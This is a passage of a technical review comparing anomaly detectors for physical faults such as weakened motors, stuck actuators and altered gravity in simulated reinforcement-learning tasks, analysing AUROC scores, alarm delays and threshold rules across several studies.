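The settings are more likely to be absolute values. The same list gives gravity in metres per second squared and the lunar lander's main-engine power as 10 to 15, a range that includes the standard Gym lander's value of 13. If the settings were multipliers, an engine ten times as strong as normal would throw the craft about, yet the policy's average return was still positive.

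The benchmark's code, *Anomalous RL Environments*, is a fork of Gym and PyBullet. In PyBullet's standard robots, the torque is proportional to the command times a power constant that differs from body to body. If the settings replace those constants, all four robots get weaker motors:

| Robot | Setting | Standard constant | Remaining strength | Point-mass shift at full command | Delay by ln T / K |
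|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 2.0 standard deviations | 3 steps |
| HalfCheetah | 0.6 | 0.9 | 67% | 1.7 | 5 steps |
| Hopper | 0.65 | 0.75 | 87% | 0.7 | 31 steps |
| Walker2D | 0.35 | 0.4 | 88% | 0.6 | 35 steps |

The last two columns apply the same losses to the point mass, with one false alarm per 1,000 steps. They suggest that Ant's fault should be much easier to detect than Walker2D's, but RIQN's results don't follow that order. Its average AUROC over four physical faults (motor power, gravity and the two winds) was 0.78 on Ant, 0.83 on HalfCheetah, 0.84 on Hopper and 0.87 on Walker2D. Motor power is only a quarter of each average, so the averages don't show which body's motor fault is easiest to detect. They also give no reason to assume that the same percentage loss is equally detectable on different bodies.

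RIQN also doesn't receive the commands as input, which could make it less sensitive to a weakened motor. After several steps of slow acceleration, a recurrent network might predict more slow acceleration, just as it would if the policy were giving gentle commands. A model that receives the commands can't confuse a weakened motor with gentle commands in this way.

PEDM's score of 0.853 in the 2025 Ant test combines results for torque changes of up to 50% in either direction. If the changes were evenly spread, one run in five changed the torque by 10% or less. PEDM could have detected those small changes poorly and still scored well by detecting the large ones.

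### A stuck engine on LunarLander

The lander has four commands: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. In the July 2026 benchmark, the stuck actuator replaces some of the policy's commands with a held command, or all of them at full severity.

The kernel density detector had the highest AUROC, 0.919, and Mahalanobis distance, which is also based on states, reached 0.889. Mittag and colleagues give PEDM's average over nine anomalies (0.874) and its scores on four of the others, so its score here must lie between about 0.74 and 0.92. The upper bound is the kernel density detector's score, and the lower bound is what PEDM would have needed here to reach its average if it had equalled the best detector on the remaining four anomalies.

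A craft whose left engine keeps firing at the wrong moments tilts, turns and drifts sideways. The observation includes its position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. Normal runs contain few states in which the craft tumbles, so once it leaves its usual path, the density score stays high at every step.

The forward model receives evidence of the change less regularly. At a severity of 0.5, the engines carry out at least half of the commands as given, and those steps follow the normal physics. If the model predicted them as accurately as steps from a healthy system, its AUROC couldn't exceed 0.75, even if it detected all the other steps perfectly. In practice its AUROC can be higher, because its predictions also tend to get worse in unfamiliar states.

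The density detector is weak just after the fault begins, when the craft is still close to its normal path. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps, it also flagged 50.9% of the healthy ones, probably because of these early steps. Catching 95% means missing no more than about 17 of the 334 steps after onset, and a craft may take longer than that to reach a clearly abnormal state.

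Its lead over PEDM may not extend to larger bodies. Mittag and colleagues note that kernel density estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows, and the lander has only 8 coordinates, while their Humanoid has 45. A state-based detector would also miss a motor fault if the policy corrected for it well enough to keep the body on its usual path.

### Jammed motors on five bodies

In the November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues averaged the stuck-actuator scores on each task with those for three faults in the observations. These averages still set a minimum for the stuck actuator, because no AUROC can exceed 1. PEDM averaged 0.969 over the four faults on HalfCheetah. Even if it detected the other three perfectly, its score for the jam was at least 4 × 0.969 − 3, or about 0.88. The same calculation gives these minimums for the physical tasks:

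| Task | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Acrobot | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On the three MuJoCo robots, both detectors clearly found the jams. Each figure is an average over five severities, and ACTI's average on HalfCheetah is high enough that even the mildest jam must have scored at least 0.72. The minimums for LunarLander and Acrobot are low because the averages there allow for lower individual scores, but detection wasn't necessarily poor.

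This result is expected from the residuals in the first table. A running robot's commands reverse with every stride, so a motor stuck at one value is far from its commanded value for part of each stride. A motor that loses 10% of its strength is never off by more than a tenth of full torque, so the good results for jams are little evidence of whether a detector would find it.

### Faults that follow one command

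A damaged gearbox might slip only under high torque, or a valve might stick only when it opens fully. On the July benchmark's main-engine fault in LunarLander, PEDM had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors, at 0.636, but it raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs, partly because its threshold was very high.

The November study required the triggering command to occur at 20 to 80% of normal steps, for each of five policies. LunarLander and Ant failed this condition. HalfCheetah and Humanoid dropped out because the fault didn't produce five distinct levels of effect. That left Acrobot and the video game Breakout, with these average AUROCs:

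| Detector | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.630 | 0.894 |
| ACTI without commands | 0.622 | 0.897 |
| ACTI with a score for unusual state–command pairs | 0.645 | 0.888 |
| PEDM | 0.622 | 0.600 |
| Single forward model | 0.565 | 0.610 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.512 | 0.519 |

If the affected command occurs at a fifth of the steps and the rest look normal, a detector that scores steps one at a time can't exceed an AUROC of 0.6, because the normal-looking steps dilute the signal. PEDM's AUROC on Breakout is also 0.6, but the command may have occurred more often and produced weaker residuals each time.

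ACTI averages its score over 20 steps, so one faulty step also raises the scores of the normal steps that follow. If the command occurs at every fifth step, each full window contains four faulty steps. Suppose each of those has a calibrated score of 3.7, as the weak-motor step did in the earlier example, and normal steps average 0.68. The window then averages about 1.3, nearly four standard deviations above normal. Almost every step after the onset therefore looks abnormal, although four in five followed the usual physics.

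Averaging helps less when the commands come in a single burst. If the same 100 faulty steps out of 500 are consecutive, only 119 windows include any of them. The other 381 look normal, so the AUROC can't exceed about 0.62. A lander that fires its main engine mostly during the final descent would be closer to this case than to the evenly spaced one.

On Acrobot, ACTI averaged over the same 20 steps and still scored only 0.630, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The fault shrinks the movement, which takes energy out of the swing, and a slowly swinging pendulum has little movement to shrink. Mittag and colleagues checked the command's frequency only in normal runs, so the policy may also have issued it less often once the fault had changed the motion.

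ACTI scored slightly higher with commands on Acrobot and slightly lower on Breakout, although a fault that depends on the command might be expected to favour detectors that receive it. The commands probably made little difference because the policies were almost deterministic, so the command can usually be predicted from the state. Commands would matter more if a policy often chose different ones in the same state.

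Breakout has no motors, and its fault alters the recorded game screens. Its score of 0.90 shows that averaging can recover an intermittent signal, but an engineer could expect results closer to those for Acrobot and LunarLander from a valve or gearbox that fails under one command.

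## Do ensemble, recurrent or quantile detectors find physical changes best?

A single detector can combine ensembles, recurrent networks and quantile networks, so a more useful question is how much each component helps when the physics changes. RIQN, from 2021, is an ensemble of recurrent quantile networks, while PEDM is an ensemble without memory. The 2021 study removed some of the components one at a time. The November 2026 study compared more detectors on more policies, but mostly on faults in the recorded data.

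### Four detectors on seven tasks

For each of their seven tasks, Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 normal runs for training and 1,000 test runs for each of eight faults. Four affected the sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and a slowly growing error. The other four changed the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered lengths, masses and motor power.

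They compared four detectors: plain RIQN, a version of RIQN that averages its samples between prediction steps, a recurrent network that predicts one value per coordinate, and a random forest. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, received a fixed window of recent observations. Each detector was an ensemble of five models. The table gives the average AUROC for the four dynamics changes, with predictions one step ahead.

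| Task | RIQN | RIQN with averaged samples | Recurrent network, single values | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.834 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.808 |
| CartPole | 0.839 | 0.846 | 0.765 | 0.781 |
| LunarLander | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Ant | 0.783 | 0.816 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.744 |
| Hopper | 0.836 | 0.783 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| Walker2D | 0.867 | 0.800 | 0.764 | 0.789 |
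| Average | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.774 |

RIQN found sensor faults much more easily, scoring at least 0.979 on every task except Walker2D. A reading that drops to zero is immediately wrong by a large amount, while a weaker motor changes the velocity gradually.

The exception, Walker2D, may be a misprint. Its published scores for sensor faults are 0.740 for RIQN and 0.996 for the random forest, but the random forest never scored above 0.844 on the other six tasks. If the four Walker2D scores were printed in reverse order, physical changes were harder for RIQN to detect than sensor faults on all seven tasks.

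Danesh and Fern rank plain RIQN first overall, but the dynamics results don't clearly support that. The version with averaged samples scored higher on four of the seven tasks, and the two versions' average scores differ by only 0.006.

As the paper describes them, the two versions should also be identical in this test, because averaging happens between successive predictions and a one-step forecast has no intermediate prediction to average. If nothing else differed, the gaps between the two columns show how much scores can vary between training runs. The largest gap is 0.067, on Walker2D, so a lead of a few hundredths on a single task is weak evidence that one detector is better.

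### Memory, ensembles and quantiles

Removing one component at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes. The scores in the table below are averages over all eight faults, again for one-step predictions.

| Detector | Acrobot | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Full RIQN | 0.890 | 0.865 |
| One model instead of five | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| No recurrent memory | 0.783 | 0.798 |

The version without recurrent memory received a window of past observations instead, so the test compares learned memory with a fixed window. Danesh and Fern tried changing this version's settings but could not improve it. At a horizon of ten steps, removing the memory lowered the score by 0.053 on Acrobot and 0.100 on Ant.

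Part of this benefit may come from memory helping RIQN work out what the policy is doing, since it receives only observations and not commands. A forward model that receives the command needs memory less, at least when the observation includes velocities. The recurrent network with single-value predictions also scored below the random forest on five of the seven tasks when the dynamics changed, so memory alone didn't guarantee an advantage.

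Danesh and Fern compared an ensemble of five models with a single model on all seven tasks. The ensemble scored higher on every task, with gains from 0.028 on CartPole to 0.075 on Acrobot and an average gain of 0.051. At ten steps, the average gain was 0.035.

Comparing RIQN with the single-value recurrent network gives the best estimate of how much quantiles help, since the two have similar architectures. RIQN led by an average of 0.051 on dynamics changes, with leads ranging from 0.004 on Acrobot and HalfCheetah to 0.104 on Walker2D. The version with averaged samples beat the single-value network on six of the seven tasks and practically tied on HalfCheetah. Quantiles therefore help fairly consistently, although how much is uncertain.

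The reason for RIQN's advantage is less clear. Danesh and Fern attribute it to RIQN's ability to represent randomness in the environment, but their simulators are largely deterministic. Two other differences could also contribute. RIQN draws eight samples from each model, so its score averages 40 predictions instead of five, and it trains on a different loss.

The memory and ensemble results don't show how much either helps with physical changes alone, because half of the faults affected the sensors. They also don't match the separate results for the two groups of faults. On Acrobot, RIQN scored 1.000 for sensor faults and 0.834 for dynamics changes, which average 0.917, but its combined score was 0.890. The perfect sensor score is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that RIQN detected slow sensor drift significantly worse than other sensor faults at this horizon. It is therefore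 safer to compare scores within a table than between tables.

The results are reasonable evidence that an ensemble of recurrent quantile networks detects changes better than simpler versions do, even though the tests used one policy per task and no correction for drift. They aren't precise enough to show which component matters most for detecting a heavier body or a weaker motor.

### Fifteen detectors in 2026

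The November 2026 study by Mittag and colleagues avoids several of these problems. It uses six tasks with ten policies each and scores fifteen detectors by matched-time comparison. But it includes neither RIQN nor any other recurrent forward model, so it can't confirm the 2021 findings about memory and quantiles.

Its main ranking uses the four faults that passed the severity checks on every task: the stuck actuator, random noise in the observations, coordinates set to zero, and a sudden shift of all coordinates together with a larger spread. The researchers applied the last three to recordings of finished runs, so the policy never reacted to them. Three quarters of the ranking therefore measures how well detectors find corrupted data rather than changed physics.

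Dynamics scaling on LunarLander and Acrobot gives a useful comparison, though it is only a rough stand-in for a change in mass or friction. The table includes DEXTER, a 2024 detector that uses statistics of recent observations instead of a forward model. All scores are averages over five severities.

| Detector | Four shared faults, six tasks | Dynamics scaling, LunarLander | Dynamics scaling, Acrobot |
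|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.805 | 0.96 |
| ACTI without commands | 0.949 | 0.803 | 0.936 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.790 | 0.948 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.737 | 0.766 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 0.723 | 0.621 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.536 | 0.587 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.545 | 0.537 |
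| CUSUM on the states | 0.740 | 0.490 | 0.414 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.602 | 0.554 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 0.558 | 0.368 |

Under dynamics scaling, the ensemble detector PEDM leads the single forward model by 0.104 on LunarLander and 0.080 on Acrobot. When the scaling increased gradually, it led by 0.096 on both tasks. Its lead in the main ranking is only 0.006, which alone might not justify the extra computing time. PEDM takes about 222 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 0.6 for the single model.

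This is hard to see in the main ranking, partly because the ranking gives the video game Breakout the same weight as each physical task. The single model beat PEDM by 0.016 on Breakout, but PEDM beat the single model by 0.014 to 0.023 on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid.

PEDM also uses a different scoring formula from the single model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having several networks. The result still supports using PEDM as a whole when the motion itself changes.

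Ensemble disagreement trailed PEDM by only 0.053 in the main ranking, probably because corrupted observations gave the networks unfamiliar inputs. Under dynamics scaling, the gap was 0.254 on LunarLander and 0.361 on Acrobot. For changes in the motion, the study's clearest finding is that prediction error works much better than disagreement.

### Where ACTI's lead comes from

ACTI scored 0.041 higher than PEDM in the main ranking (95% confidence interval 0.037 to 0.044). Its lead was largest at the weakest of the five severity levels, where ACTI scored 0.923, PEDM 0.827, the single forward model 0.809 and DEXTER 0.780. At the strongest levels, the detectors with transition models scored within about 0.02 of each other.

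These results come from the same four faults, so they are weak evidence about small physical changes. ACTI led by 0.104 on Breakout, which accounts for about two fifths of its overall lead. On the three MuJoCo robots, its lead ranged from 0.007 to 0.021. Under dynamics scaling, it led by about 0.01 on Acrobot and 0.015 on LunarLander, where the two confidence intervals overlap. When the scaling increased gradually on LunarLander, PEDM led by 0.729 to 0.724.

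Mittag and colleagues tested which parts of ACTI were responsible for its performance. ACTI compares a forward model with a backward one, which was meant to separate anomalies from transitions that are merely hard to predict. Those transitions should have a low likelihood in both directions, so the comparison should cancel out the effect of their difficulty.

Using a backward model alongside the forward one didn't help. ACTI-Forward, which has no backward model, had an average AUROC 0.002 higher than ACTI's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. ACTI-Forward did have a significantly higher area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many alarms are correct as the detector catches more of the anomalies. A backward model alone also did about as well as the pair. The researchers suggest that adjusting for the time step may already remove much of the shared difficulty.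 The two models also train on the same transitions, so their errors may be correlated.

At the middle severity level, the method's 20-step average improved the result by 0.040 and its adjustment for the time step by 0.009, compared with 0.010 for the commands over all five levels. Adding a score for unusual pairs of states and commands did not help.

On Breakout, the detector needed to count deviations from normal in both directions, because faults made some transitions look more ordinary than usual and others less. At the middle severity, the combined forward and backward score reached an AUROC of 0.922 when the detector counted both increases and decreases. Counting only increases gave 0.491 and counting only decreases gave 0.548, both near chance.

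The gain from averaging is almost exactly as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM. PEDM was scored on single transitions, so averaging its scores over 20 steps might close much of the gap. The study didn't test this, so it's unclear whether ACTI has a better forward model or just a better way of combining scores over time.

ACTI-Forward still has the practical advantage of needing little computation. ACTI scores a transition in 1.7 microseconds, less than a hundredth of the time PEDM takes, and the forward-only version needs one model instead of two. An engineer who can run only a small network could therefore choose ACTI-Forward without an obvious loss of accuracy in detecting physical changes.

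### Detectors without a forward model

Nasvytis and colleagues introduced DEXTER in 2024 as an alternative to prediction error. DEXTER takes the last ten values of each state coordinate and calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these statistics are. It repeatedly splits the training data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest, which is lower for unusual points. DEXTER averages the scores over all coordinates.

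When only the noise's correlation over time changed, DEXTER had the best score in 30 of 32 cases, and PEDM was often close to chance. A vibrating joint or a dirty sensor could cause such noise, but these tests don't measure how well the detectors find changes in mass or motor strength.

They also ran ten kinds of minor and severe change from the 2023 paper that introduced PEDM, five on CartPole and five on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. Two of the five on each task directly concern actuators and mass. One multiplies the policy's commands by a constant factor, and the other multiplies body mass.

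| Change | PEDM, minor | DEXTER, minor | PEDM, severe | DEXTER, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, command strength | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| CartPole, body mass | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Reacher, command strength | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Reacher, body mass | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Across all ten kinds of change, DEXTER performed best in nine of the comparisons on minor changes and PEDM in nine of those on severe changes. Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that combining the two might work best.

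DEXTER's advantage on minor changes is hard to interpret, because its average score fell from 0.74 for minor changes to 0.65 for severe ones, and larger changes should normally be easier to detect. Its ten-step window may explain why it reacts slowly, but a slow reaction would make severe changes harder to detect than minor ones only if severe changes ended many runs before the window had filled with steps from after the change.

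DEXTER's ten minor scores also all lie between 0.71 and 0.76, although the changes range from a heavier body to random errors in the commands. This could happen if DEXTER's output depended mostly on the time within the run, since the study compared steps before and after the onset. DEXTER did pass the November test for drift on healthy runs, but that test used different tasks, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

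In later tests, reported in the 2025 paper *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, PEDM detected altered physical parameters better than DEXTER in all four tasks. The margin was only 0.014 on CartPole, but on Ant, where the change was in motor torque, PEDM scored 0.853 and DEXTER 0.512. DEXTER won all four comparisons when the researchers randomly disturbed the actions. A forward model wasn't always necessary. On CartPole, a detector based on the policy's own uncertainty scored 0.750 for altered parameters, higher than both PEDM and DEXTER.

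In the November 2026 tests, DEXTER also trailed PEDM at the weakest severity level, by 0.047. This makes it unlikely that DEXTER has a general advantage on weak faults. It doesn't directly overturn the 2024 result for small physical changes, because most of the faults tested in 2026 were in the observations.

Aljaafari and colleagues simplified the approach in 2025. Their detector, DEEDEE, replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics per coordinate with two: the average of the last ten values, and a measure of how similar the newest value is to the other nine. The similarity is

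k = 1.5 exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the newest value and the earlier ones, and σ is a scale that the researchers tune.

For the point mass under full command, velocity normally rises by 5 cm/s per step. The newest value differs from the earlier ones by 5, 10, and so on up to 45 cm/s, which gives d = 7,125. With σ = 100, the similarity is 0.74. If the actuator gain falls to 0.6, velocity rises by only 3 cm/s per step, d falls to 2,565 and the similarity increases to 1.16. DEEDEE could detect this difference, but like RIQN it doesn't receive the command, so it can't distinguish a weak actuator from a smaller command.

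Training DEEDEE on 45 episodes of 100 steps took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. On Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, DEEDEE's average score over ten physical and command changes was 0.835, while DEXTER scored 0.843 and PEDM 0.744.

PEDM may have had too little data on Pusher, where it scored exactly 0.5 for both the minor and the severe change in command strength. Its training episodes provided only 4,500 transitions if they were as long as those in the timing test. On Reacher, PEDM scored 0.95 for the severe change, while DEEDEE scored 0.65. The Pusher result is therefore evidence that simple statistics can outperform a forward model when that model performs poorly, but not that they are generally better at detecting a weaker motor.

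DEEDEE's scores also often don't rise with the size of the change. In seven of the ten combinations of task and change, the minor and severe scores are identical to two decimal places. For body mass on Reacher, both are 0.72. The average alone scored 0.68 for both sizes and the similarity measure 0.51, so the detector relied mostly on where the arm was and how fast it moved. An arm that moves towards a target and then stops will have different averages early and late in a run even if the physics stays the same, which could inflate scores that compare steps before and after the onset.

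DEXTER's results for the same change are also uncertain. Aljaafari and colleagues give scores of 0.85 and 0.88 for minor and severe mass changes on Reacher, while the 2024 paper gives 0.71 and 0.73. DEXTER's other eight Reacher scores are the same in both papers, and 0.85 and 0.88 are also its scores for body mass on Pusher, so the difference may be a copying error.

### What can be ranked

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) comes closest to comparing the families directly, by testing PEDM against RIQN. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, the two performed equally well on the 2021 benchmark, and PEDM did better on almost all the new tests with altered dynamics.

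That result favours PEDM over RIQN, but it doesn't show that ensembles beat recurrent or quantile networks. RIQN is also an ensemble, and the two detectors differ in their inputs and scoring formulas. Many of the new tests altered the commands before they reached the body, which gives PEDM a clear advantage because it receives the original command as input.

None of these studies compares ensemble, recurrent and quantile versions of the same forward model on the same physical changes, with the same inputs and scoring formula. For a large change in mass or motor strength, the evidence favours PEDM over RIQN, DEXTER and ensemble disagreement. ACTI-Forward is a strong alternative, but the tests on changed motion don't show a clear difference in performance between its family of detectors and PEDM. There isn't enough evidence to say which detector is best for changes of 10 or 20%.

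A fair test would start with one small forward model that receives the commands, then add memory, quantile outputs, more networks and a 20-step average separately. It would need to apply the same small step changes in mass and actuator gain to every version, on several policies. The 20-step average should be tested first, because it takes almost no compute and produced the largest gain in the 2026 ablations.

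## How soon after the change does the alarm sound?

Published delays range from under 2 steps to more than 300, and much of the difference comes from how researchers set the alarm threshold. With a strict threshold, the alarm doesn't sound until the error is very large. With a loose one, it sounds soon after almost any change, but some of those alarms would have sounded even if nothing had changed.

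| Test | Detector | Change | Threshold | Average delay | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern, 2021, seven tasks | RIQN | wind, gravity, body parts and motor power | one fixed CUSUM setting | 2.6 to 6.7 steps | 7 to 16% |
| Mittag and colleagues, July 2026, LunarLander | PEDM | every change of state multiplied by 2.2 | highest score on held-out normal data | 297 of 334 steps | very few expected |
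| Mittag and colleagues, November 2026, six tasks | PEDM | three faults in the observations and a stuck actuator | 95th percentile of normal scores | 12.5 steps | 4.9% |

None of these averages is for a change in mass or motor strength alone. The few delays measured for such changes come from a 2024 study that used yet another threshold rule.

### Alarms that would have sounded anyway

A detector that flagged 10% of all steps at random would raise its first alarm about 10 steps after any fault, on average, without using the robot's data at all. The 2021 false-alarm rates give this random wait for each task:

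| Task | RIQN's delay | Random wait at RIQN's rate | Random forest's delay | Random wait at the forest's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 4.2 | 11 | 7.3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 3.6 | 6 | 8.9 | 5 |
| LunarLander | 6.7 | 13 | 8.0 | 7 |
| Ant | 2.6 | 14 | 8.0 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.7 | 10 | 10.5 | 7 |
| Hopper | 5.2 | 8 | 7.6 | 7 |
| Walker2D | 4.4 | 9 | 6.4 | 6 |

RIQN was faster than random flags on every task, by factors of 1.6 on Hopper to 5.5 on Ant. The random forest was slower than random flags on six of the seven tasks, which can happen when false alarms come in bursts with long gaps between them. Its seemingly short delays are therefore not evidence that it responded to the changes.

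Across all four detectors, the alarm came only about one step later for physical changes than for sensor faults, although the physical changes had much lower AUROCs. The detectors raise so many false alarms that one soon follows any fault, so faults that are easy to detect and faults that are hard to detect have similar delays.

### The price of a 5% threshold

PEDM's delay of 12.5 steps in the November study also depends on frequent false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5% means about 50 flagged steps in a normal 1,000-step episode. The fault begins a third of the way through, so the detector will already have flagged about 17 steps by then. The delay doesn't include these false alarms. If the first alarm stopped the robot, almost no run would reach the fault.

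Even a barely detectable fault can have a short delay at this threshold. Suppose the point mass loses 10% of its motor strength at full command, and a detector flags squared residuals above the normal 95th percentile. The fault raises the share of flagged steps only from 5% to about 8%, and the AUROC is 0.54. The first alarm still comes after about 13 steps on average, close to PEDM's figure. PEDM's delay alone would not show that it detected most of the faults in the November test, but its average AUROC of 0.917 does.

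The other detectors had nearly the same false-alarm rate but very different delays. ACTI took 11.1 steps to detect the change, the single forward model 11.8, ensemble disagreement 27.1, DEXTER 46.4 and CUSUM on the states 182.5. ACTI's lead over PEDM was not statistically significant.

If 5% of steps were flagged at random, the first flag would come after about 20 steps on average, so CUSUM's false alarms must come in long bursts. Once its sum is high, it can stay above the threshold for many steps, so 50 flagged steps may be a single alarm for CUSUM but dozens of separate alarms for another detector. Comparing detectors at the same share of flagged steps is therefore not a fair comparison.

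### Why the best ranking came with a late alarm

In the July benchmark, PEDM had the highest AUROC for dynamics scaling, 0.927, but took 297 steps, or about 6 seconds of flight, to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to PEDM's threshold, which was set at the highest score on held-out normal data. Many scores from faulty runs were higher than normal scores from the same time step but below that maximum.

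A few unusual steps in the normal data can delay the alarm when the threshold is the largest normal error. Suppose 5,000 normal steps have independent, normally distributed errors. The largest will be about 3.7 standard deviations. A motor at 60% strength shifts the point mass's residual by 2 standard deviations, so about 4% of faulty steps exceed the threshold and the alarm takes about 23 steps.

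If a tenth of the normal steps have three times as much scatter, as they might when a foot or a landing leg touches the ground, the largest error is about 9 standard deviations. The weak motor then almost never triggers an alarm during smooth motion. The AUROC remains high because most normal scores are still small. A hard touchdown may have set PEDM's threshold in this way. Collecting more normal data doesn't help, because it can only raise the maximum.

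Most other detectors in the benchmark used a high percentile of normal scores instead. The detector based on time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC (0.899) for dynamics scaling and raised its alarm after 27 steps. The gap of 270 steps is probably due more to the two threshold rules than to the detectors.

A fast alarm can also be accidental. When the scaling applied only while the main engine fired, CUSUM was the fastest detector, at 146 steps. However, its AUROC was 0.470, meaning its scores were no higher than in normal runs, so its alarms were probably unrelated to the change.

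### Runs without an alarm

Both 2026 studies count a run with no alarm as a delay lasting until the end of the episode, so these silent runs can make up most of the average delay. In the July study, each one added 334 steps to the total. PEDM's average of 297 steps over 20 runs could mean that 3 runs raised an alarm after about 90 steps and 17 stayed silent, or that all 20 raised one about 37 steps before the end. An operator would want to know which, so a study should report the share of silent runs separately.

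In November, a run with no alarm counted as a delay of about 333 steps on LunarLander and Acrobot and 667 on the other tasks. Since PEDM's delay averaged 12.5 steps, at most about 4% of its runs can have had no alarm. Danesh and Fern don't say how they counted such runs, but given their false-alarm rates, there were probably very few.

The 2024 tests by Nasvytis and colleagues included changes in body mass and in command strength, which acts like actuator gain. They added a CUSUM rule to the PEDM and DEXTER detectors and set its threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would raise an alarm. If a run raised no alarm, they counted its detection delay as a full episode, about 200 steps.

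| Change | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | DEXTER, minor | DEXTER, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, command strength | 153.1 | 1.7 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| CartPole, body mass | 151.3 | 2.9 | 46.2 | 50.9 |
| Reacher, command strength | 199.6 | 196.6 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| Reacher, body mass | 199.3 | 201.0 | 53.7 | 52.1 |

On CartPole, PEDM detected the severe changes almost immediately but probably raised no alarm in many of the runs with minor changes. On Reacher it hardly ever raised an alarm, even for the severe change in command strength, where its AUROC was 0.95. This may be because the arm's fast first movement produces large errors in normal runs too, so the threshold has to be higher than the sum of those errors.

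DEXTER's delays are all between 44.8 and 53.7 steps, whatever the task or the size of the change, so it is doubtful that the changes determined when its alarms sounded.

The false-alarm rate may also have exceeded the 1% limit. In the paper's pseudocode, the CUSUM can fall below zero while the researchers set the threshold, but during testing it resets to zero whenever it would go negative. On the same data, the test sum is therefore never lower than the calibration sum and often higher, which should make false alarms more common.

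The measured delay also depends on when counting starts. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts from the first step at which the change is observable. If a motor weakens while the policy commands no torque, the change can't be observed until the next torque command, so counting from the onset includes that wait as well as the detector's own delay. Operators care about the total, but comparisons of detectors should exclude the wait.

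### Averaging the scores

ACTI's 20-step average raised its AUROC at the middle severity level from 0.929 to 0.969, but lengthened its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Mittag and colleagues also tried windows of 5, 10 and 50 steps and report that a 5-step window keeps most of the accuracy with a shorter delay.

Four extra steps take 0.2 seconds on HalfCheetah, which may not matter much. The extra delay could differ for weaker faults, since ACTI's average delay over all five severity levels was 11.1 steps.

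Averaging also interrupts the operator less often, a benefit that neither AUROC nor delay measures. Successive 20-step averages share 19 of their 20 values, so false alarms tend to cluster. With independent, normally distributed scores and a threshold at the 95th percentile, a 1,000-step episode has about 48 separate false alarms without averaging. With a 20-step average it has about 13, each lasting about four steps. The share of flagged steps is 5% in both cases.

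### Predicting further ahead

A ten-step forecast responds to a new fault more slowly than a one-step forecast, because at first most of the ten steps it covers came before the fault.

With its motor at 60% strength, the point mass gains 2 cm/s less than expected at every step, and the disturbances at each step have a standard deviation of 1 cm/s. A one-step forecast is therefore off by 2 standard deviations from the first faulty step. A ten-step forecast is also off by 2 cm/s after one faulty step, but the disturbances over ten steps add up to a standard deviation of 3.2 cm/s, so the error is only 0.6 standard deviations. The ten-step forecast's error does not exceed 2 standard deviations until the fourth faulty step.

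The signal from the ten-step forecast keeps growing until all ten steps come after the change. Adding up ten one-step residuals gives the same result for this mass, and a CUSUM rule can raise the alarm earlier if the evidence is already strong. In the 2021 tests by Danesh and Fern, the delay grew by about the length of the horizon, so a 4-step delay would become about 24 steps with a 20-step horizon. Longer horizons didn't reduce false alarms either.

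### Changes that build up slowly

The July benchmark also tested a gradual change on LunarLander, where the scaling of the motion grew steadily for 200 steps and then stayed constant. PEDM took an average of 326 of the 334 steps to detect the change, so in nearly every run it raised no alarm or raised one close to the end. The detector based on time-series features took 81 steps, although its AUROC was lower (0.799 against 0.869 for PEDM).

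The slow start explains only part of PEDM's delay. PEDM needed 297 steps even when the full change came at once, and in the gradual test only 134 steps remained after the scaling reached full strength. A lower threshold would probably have helped more than a detector designed for drift.

Gradual changes take longer to detect, even under ideal conditions. If the point mass suddenly loses 10% of its motor strength, the theoretical delay rule gives a delay of 55 steps at one false alarm per 1,000 steps. If the loss builds up evenly over 200 steps, accumulating the same amount of evidence takes about 188 steps, and by then the motor has lost 9.4% of its strength. Halving the speed of the drift multiplies the delay by about 1.6.

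Real wear is usually much slower than the change in this test, where 200 steps of LunarLander last only 4 seconds. A bearing that wears out over months barely changes during one episode. To detect the wear, an engineer could compare average scores from similar episodes weeks apart. The normal data would have to come from when the robot was new, because regularly updating the threshold with recent runs would gradually make the wear count as normal.

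### Choosing a threshold

The right rule depends mainly on what an alarm triggers and how much normal data is available.

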